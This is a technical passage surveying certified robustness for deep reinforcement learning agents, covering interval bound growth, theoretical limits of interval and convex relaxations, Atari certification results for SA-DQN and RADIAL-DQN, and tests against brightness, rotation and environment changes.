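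The explosion of intervals in untrained networks, described earlier, depends on how many inputs each neuron has. If each neuron has $n$ inputs with weights of size $\sqrt{2/n}$, a common scale for initializing ReLU networks, IBP multiplies the interval radius by $n\sqrt{2/n} = \sqrt{2n}$. ReLU then halves the radius on average, so it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n/2}$ per layer.

The table shows this rule applied to an untrained version of the Atari network that Oikarinen and colleagues describe. The input is a single screen with $\varepsilon = 1/255$. The output layer has no ReLU, so its factor is $\sqrt{2n}$.

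| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Growth factor | Interval radius after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 | 5.7 | 0.022 |
| Second convolution | 512 | 16 | 0.35 |
| Third convolution | 576 | 17 | 6.0 |
| Fully connected | 3,136 | 40 | 240 |
| Output | 512 | 32 | 7,600 |

The outputs are around 0.7 in size, so bounds of plus or minus 7,600 are too wide to rule anything out. If one action leads by 1, interval bounds can certify it only for perturbations up to about 1/7,600 of a brightness step. Another layer with 512 inputs per neuron would make the bounds 16 times wider. Quadrupling the number of inputs per neuron doubles the factor by which a layer widens the bounds, and doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles the final radius.

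Certificates remain vacuous after ordinary training. Fischer and colleagues measured an average certified radius of 0.001 brightness steps for their ordinary DQN in Bank Heist, and smaller averages in the other four games.

Certified training has to reduce this growth by a factor of thousands. One way is to make each neuron depend on fewer inputs. A neuron with 512 weights of 0.0625 and one with two weights of 1 respond about equally strongly to random inputs, since the squares of their weights add up to 2 in both cases. But the absolute weights add up to 32 in the first neuron and only 2 in the second, so the second has narrower bounds. However, it can't combine weak evidence from many places, which may be part of the reason certified networks are less accurate.

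### What intervals cannot prove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, asked whether better training could remove the looseness. In their main example, a network must give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. The points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust at each of them for every radius below 1. They proved that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows intervals to verify robustness at all three points for all of these radii.

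Such a network must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because its output changes sign there. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network gives the same output at two inputs, some interval strictly between them has bounds that include that output. For this network, some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore has bounds that include 0, so the proof of a positive output fails at some radius below 1.

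The simplest suitable network is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $1 - |x|$. If $x$ lies between $-r$ and $r$, each ReLU lies between 0 and $r$, and the lower bound is $1 - 2r$. The true minimum is $1 - r$, so intervals certify the middle point only up to 0.5. A steeper network does better:

$$f(x) = 1 - k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - 1 + \tfrac{1}{k}\right) - k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(-x - 1 + \tfrac{1}{k}\right)$$

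Its certified radius at the middle point is $1 - 1/(2k)$, or 0.95 for $k = 10$ and 0.995 for $k = 100$, and it certifies the outer points at every radius below 1. The theorem therefore still allows a network to certify these points at any fixed radius below 1.

Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem is a weak explanation, because researchers certify CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255 or 8/255, and images of different classes usually differ by far more than twice that radius in at least one pixel. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), the same three researchers had proved that any continuous function on a bounded, closed region can be approximated as closely as desired by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are almost as tight as the true range. Such a network exists,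 but finding it may be hard. Mirman and colleagues cite work showing that converting an arbitrary network into one that intervals can analyse is NP-hard.

The second theorem applies to a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. The points are again 2 apart, with alternating labels of 1 and −1 that the network must output exactly. For a radius $\alpha$ of at most 1, interval analysis cannot certify such a network on $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points. The threshold is 9 points for a radius of 0.5 and 25 for a radius of 0.1, even though some one-hidden-layer networks are robust on these points. Each change of direction in the output needs another neuron. Far along the line, many neurons are active, and their slopes largely cancel in the true output, but their interval widths add up.

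Both theorems cover ReLU and similar non-decreasing activation functions, but not the absolute value, which gives exact interval bounds on $1 - |x|$. But in preliminary experiments, switching to functions like the absolute value did not make networks easier to train or certify.

### What single-neuron relaxations cannot prove

Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependencies that intervals lose. For a single unstable ReLU, the tightest convex region is a triangle, bounded above by the usual line and below by two lines, of slope 0 and slope 1. DeepPoly and CROWN use only one of the lower lines.

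Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much solving the triangle problem exactly would improve certification. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers took more than 22 processor-years. The exact solutions barely narrowed the gap between what faster relaxations could certify and what PGD attacks could break. They found this "barrier" experimentally in particular networks and did not prove that it holds in general.

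A theorem came later, in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023). It concerns the larger of two numbers, which a network can compute with one ReLU:

$$\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$$

If $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, so does the larger of them, which a ReLU network can compute as $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. Intervals give an upper bound of 2, because they allow $y$ and $x - y$ to be 1 at the same time. The triangle's upper line gives $y + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - y + 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + y + 1)$, which is at most 1.5. By the theorem, no finite ReLU network computes the maximum in a way that makes the triangle bounds exact for every box of inputs. Close approximations remain possible, and functions of a single variable are much easier to bound exactly.

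Several methods get past the limit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes each ReLU in terms of all the inputs to its neuron instead of only their weighted sum, which gives tighter bounds than the triangle while still treating neurons one at a time. Multi-neuron relaxations bound several ReLUs jointly. According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), grouping $k$ neurons is as precise as any layer-by-layer relaxation can be if no layer has more than $k$ neurons. An Atari network has hundreds or thousands of neurons per layer, so $k$ would have to be that large to meet that condition. Branch-and-bound gets the exact answer in the example with one split, since the larger number is $x$ in one case and $y$ in the other, but it may need an enormous number of splits in a large network.

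These theorems do not rule out certifying a robust agent, and SA-DQN agents have had every action in Pong certified. In practice, certification is limited by the difficulty of finding suitable weights and by how those weights affect the agent's play.

### Small gaps between actions

Loose bounds are more of a problem for agents because their actions often have similar values. Suppose the best action has a value of 10 and a wrong action wastes one step, after which the agent can continue as before. With a discount factor of 0.99, the wrong action is worth $0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$. To certify the best action, the verifier must bound the difference between the two values to within 0.1, or 1 percent of the best action's value.

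More frequent decisions shrink the gap. An agent that acts four times as often, with the same discounting per second, has a discount factor of about 0.9975 per step. A wasted step then loses only 0.025, but a single uncertified step can still end the proof about the return. An agent that ignores its input avoids this difficulty but plays badly.

### Stacked screens

When a DQN receives the last four screens as input, the certificate depends on which of them an attacker can change. Fischer and colleagues certified their agents against independent changes to all 28,224 pixel values in the four screens. They wrote that attacks on single frames "conceptually fit the setting", but chose attacks on whole stacks because these were more efficient.

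Whether a proof succeeds can depend on whether the perturbation may change every screen the agent sees or only the newest. Suppose an agent judges motion from one pixel in the two newest screens, and its lead for "up" over "down" is 5 times the difference between the pixel's newest brightness and its previous one. If the lead is 0.03 and each brightness can change by at most $\varepsilon = 1/255$, the proof fails when both screens can change, because the lead can fall by $10/255 \approx 0.039$, but succeeds when only the newest can change, because the lead can then fall by only about 0.020.

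However, a certificate for the newest screen alone covers only the first step of an attack, because altered screens stay in the stack. By the fourth step the attacker may have altered every screen in the stack, so that decision needs the larger ball. Certifying each decision separately is still loose over a sequence, because it allows for an attacker who alters the same screen differently each time. A proof that tracked the same alteration through all four steps could be tighter.

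SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN avoid this question because their input is a single screen.

### Attacks beyond the training radius

Oikarinen and colleagues also attacked agents at three and five times their training radius. The scores below are averages over 20 episodes under a ten-step PGD attack, for agents trained at a radius of 1/255.

| Game | Method | Score at 1/255 | Score at 3/255 | Score at 5/255 |
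|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −19.75 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.05 | 27.65 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| Bank Heist | SA-DQN | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| Bank Heist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

Oikarinen and colleagues published certification rates only for perturbations of 1/255. In Pong, SA-DQN had a higher certification rate than RADIAL-DQN at that size. But when attacked with perturbations of 5/255, SA-DQN lost almost every point, while RADIAL-DQN kept a perfect score.

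RADIAL's score of 21 at 5/255 does not prove that the agent is safe at that radius, because the attack may be weak. In Freeway, both agents scored slightly higher at 3/255 than at 1/255, and Oikarinen and colleagues take such increases as a sign of a weak attack.

Certificates usually disappear quickly as the perturbation radius grows. If an action leads by 1.5, and interval slack and the network's real sensitivity together reduce that lead by 0.5 at a radius of 1/255, the guaranteed lead is 1. If the reduction grows in proportion to the radius, the guaranteed lead falls to zero at 3/255.

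### The size of certified policies

The Atari agents appear to have the largest policy networks with published action certification rates. The network in the table of interval radii has about 3.3 million weights, nearly all in its two fully connected layers. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained an IMPALA-CNN network, which they call significantly larger, on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. On unseen levels of Fruitbot, the RADIAL agent scored 26.1 without an attack and 25.8 under an attack of size 5/255, while an ordinary PPO agent fell from 26.1 to 8.5. The researchers reported no certificates for these agents.

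Robot policies vary widely in size. Walking controllers for legged robots are often networks with a few layers of a few hundred neurons, smaller than the Atari network, so size alone does not rule out certifying them. OpenVLA, a 2024 model that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions, has 7 billion weights, about 2,000 times as many as the Atari network.

Depth is a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. By the rule above, an untrained ReLU network with 32 layers of 4,096 neurons would widen an interval by a factor of about $10^{53}$. This figure does not apply directly to models such as OpenVLA, which have connections that skip layers and operations that multiply signals together. But it suggests why methods that work on five layers cannot simply be run on a much deeper model.

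### Contrast, rotation and compression

Even a tight certificate covers only the disturbances in its ball. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents with simple changes to the whole image: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, shifts of a pixel or two, changes of perspective and compression artifacts. None of these changes requires access to the agent's network.

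Such changes can look minor and still be far outside the ball. One setting multiplied every pixel's brightness by 1.2 and added 40, on a scale of 0 to 255. A pixel of brightness 100 becomes 160, a change of 60, while SA-DQN and RADIAL train for a change of 1. Shifting the picture by one pixel can change the brightness of pixels at the edge of a bright object by even more.

Korkmaz varied the strength of the compression, brightness, rotation and contrast changes, and found that ordinary agents withstood them better than SA-DQN and RADIAL agents over a wide range. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but had a negligible effect on an ordinary agent.

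A second experiment, which tested changes at fixed strengths, had less clear results. The table shows the share of the agent's score that each change removed, where 1 means the score fell to the lowest possible value.

| Change | Bank Heist: SA-DQN | Bank Heist: RADIAL | Bank Heist: ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
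| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Performance collapsed for nearly every agent, including the ordinary ones, so most of the differences are too small to rank the methods. The clear exception favours robust training. In Bank Heist, blur barely affected SA-DQN's performance but ruined the ordinary agent's. The claim that ordinary agents are more robust therefore depends on the results for the milder changes in the first experiment.

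The brightness result is also hard to reconcile with the results of the larger-radius attacks. If Korkmaz's numbers are in brightness steps, adding 3.1 to every pixel is barely more than the PGD attack at 3/255 allows. SA-DQN and RADIAL agents lost almost nothing to that attack in Pong and Bank Heist. Either PGD failed to find a simple brightening that would have defeated them, or the agents in the two studies differed in some important way. Testing the same trained agents with both methods would show which explanation is right.

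Korkmaz argues that adversarial perturbations mainly add fine detail to the image, so training against them leaves agents more vulnerable to coarser changes. The paper's frequency measurements confirm that the disturbances differ in this way, but they do not test whether training causes the vulnerability.

Interval bounds may be another cause. A neuron that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour doesn't change when the whole screen gets brighter, but interval bounds ignore this cancellation and give the neuron a radius of $2\varepsilon$. A neuron that reads one pixel has a radius of only $\varepsilon$, even though it changes with the brightness of the screen. Training on interval bounds could therefore favour neurons that depend on absolute brightness.

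### Changes to the environment itself

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, altered the environment rather than the agent's observations. They used Overcooked, a cooking game in which one agent controls two characters who make and serve soup. Before each game, an attacker could make up to three changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The agent observes the altered environment accurately, so a certificate against observation perturbations does not apply.

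RADIAL agents were trained with $\varepsilon$ rising to 1/255 and compared with ordinary agents on six kitchen layouts. Placing an object changes an entry in the agent's input by 1, which is 255 times the largest $\varepsilon$ used in training. The table shows three of the layouts. The "varied starts" agents trained with objects already on the counters.

| Layout | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | RADIAL, no attack | RADIAL, attacked | Varied starts, attacked |
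|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 341.8 | 36.8 | 273.6 | 103.1 | 221.1 |
| Double Rings | 325.2 | 39.4 | 204.6 | 15.1 | 153.7 |
| Clear Division | 549.5 | 4.9 | 303.5 | 25.3 | 114.1 |

Under attack, the RADIAL agents lost between 62 and 93 percent of their score across the six layouts, but they still outscored the ordinary agents in every layout except Double Rings. Training for robustness to small observation changes therefore helped a little against a very different disturbance, which is evidence against treating Korkmaz's results as a general law. But the RADIAL agents scored lower than the ordinary agents in every unaltered kitchen, and training with varied starts protected agents better in all six layouts.

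### Perturbation sets fitted to each variable

A single $\varepsilon$ is especially crude for a robot whose inputs are heights, angles and speeds. Chen, Liu and Katz demonstrated this in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) with an ordinary PPO agent in Hopper, adding a constant error to one input at a time. The agent's average reward was 3,548 without an error and 3,584 with an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle. The same error reduced the reward to 1,094 when added to the torso's height and to 415 when added to its rotation speed.

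Their method gives each input $i$ its own radius, which also depends on the state:

$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

Here $g_i$ measures how strongly a tiny change to input $i$ affects the expected quality of the agent's action, and $M_i$ estimates how fast that effect grows for larger changes. The constant $\kappa$ scales the box so that the estimated loss of discounted return stays within a chosen tolerance. The program computes a new box at every step.

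The tolerance has a more consistent meaning than $\varepsilon$. In HalfCheetah, the worst of four attacks with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ on every input reduced ordinary PPO's discounted return by 399 points and SA-PPO's by only 12. With fitted boxes and a tolerance of 20, the losses were 17 and 4. Across 48 combinations of agent, task and tolerance, the worst observed loss stayed within the tolerance in 77 percent of cases. Some losses far exceeded it, including one of 128 with a tolerance of 40.

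These boxes are useful for testing agents but do not certify them. Before making further approximations, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed the tolerance, but this limit contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. With their settings for PPO in HalfCheetah and a largest advantage of 1, the limit is about 8 million, while the agent's whole discounted return is about 420. A small loss also doesn't show that an agent is robust, because the method shrinks the box wherever the agent is fragile. The size of the box is more informative. In Hopper, SA-PPO's boxes were larger than those of the three other methods for almost every input.

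### Certifying other sets of changes

Defenders of certification can reply that the method works for any set of inputs that a program can enclose in sound bounds, not just one kind of ball. A box with a different radius for each input dimension needs no new mathematics, because IBP already keeps a separate radius for each neuron.

Uniform brightening is easier to certify than independent changes to every pixel. In the three-action network, add the same amount $b$ to both inputs of the observation $(1, 0.5)$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ stays at 0.5, so $h_2$ does not change, and $h_1$ becomes $1.5 + 2b$. Then

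$$A - C = 2(1.5 + 2b) - 2.5 \times 0.5 = 1.75 + 4b$$

Action A therefore keeps its lead for every brightness change smaller than about 0.44 in either direction, whereas changing the two pixels independently can produce a tie at 0.35. Even intervals can prove the 0.44 range if the program first merges the brightness change with the network's first layer. If the program treats the pixels as independent, intervals certify only 0.194, as before.

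Some of Korkmaz's other changes can be checked without bounds. Shifts of up to two whole pixels in each direction produce only 25 screens, so running the network on all of them gives an exact answer. A few fixed levels of blur or compression can be checked the same way. Rotation by any angle within a range is harder. Each pixel depends on the angle in a complicated way, so a verifier has to bound the pixels over many small ranges of angle. Oikarinen and colleagues point to an existing technique for rotations and colour changes, but leave its use with RADIAL to future work.

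The reply works only if someone can anticipate the disturbance and describe it mathematically, and a set of disturbances broad enough to cover every plausible change may again make the bounds too loose. Keeping the action stable can also be the wrong goal. If an attacker moves the image of the ball far enough in Pong, the altered screen may match a real screen that calls for a different move. In Overcooked, the cook should act differently once an onion is in the pot. A useful guarantee for the Overcooked agent would have to show that it still makes soup, which requires bounds on how the kitchen environment behaves as well as on the network.
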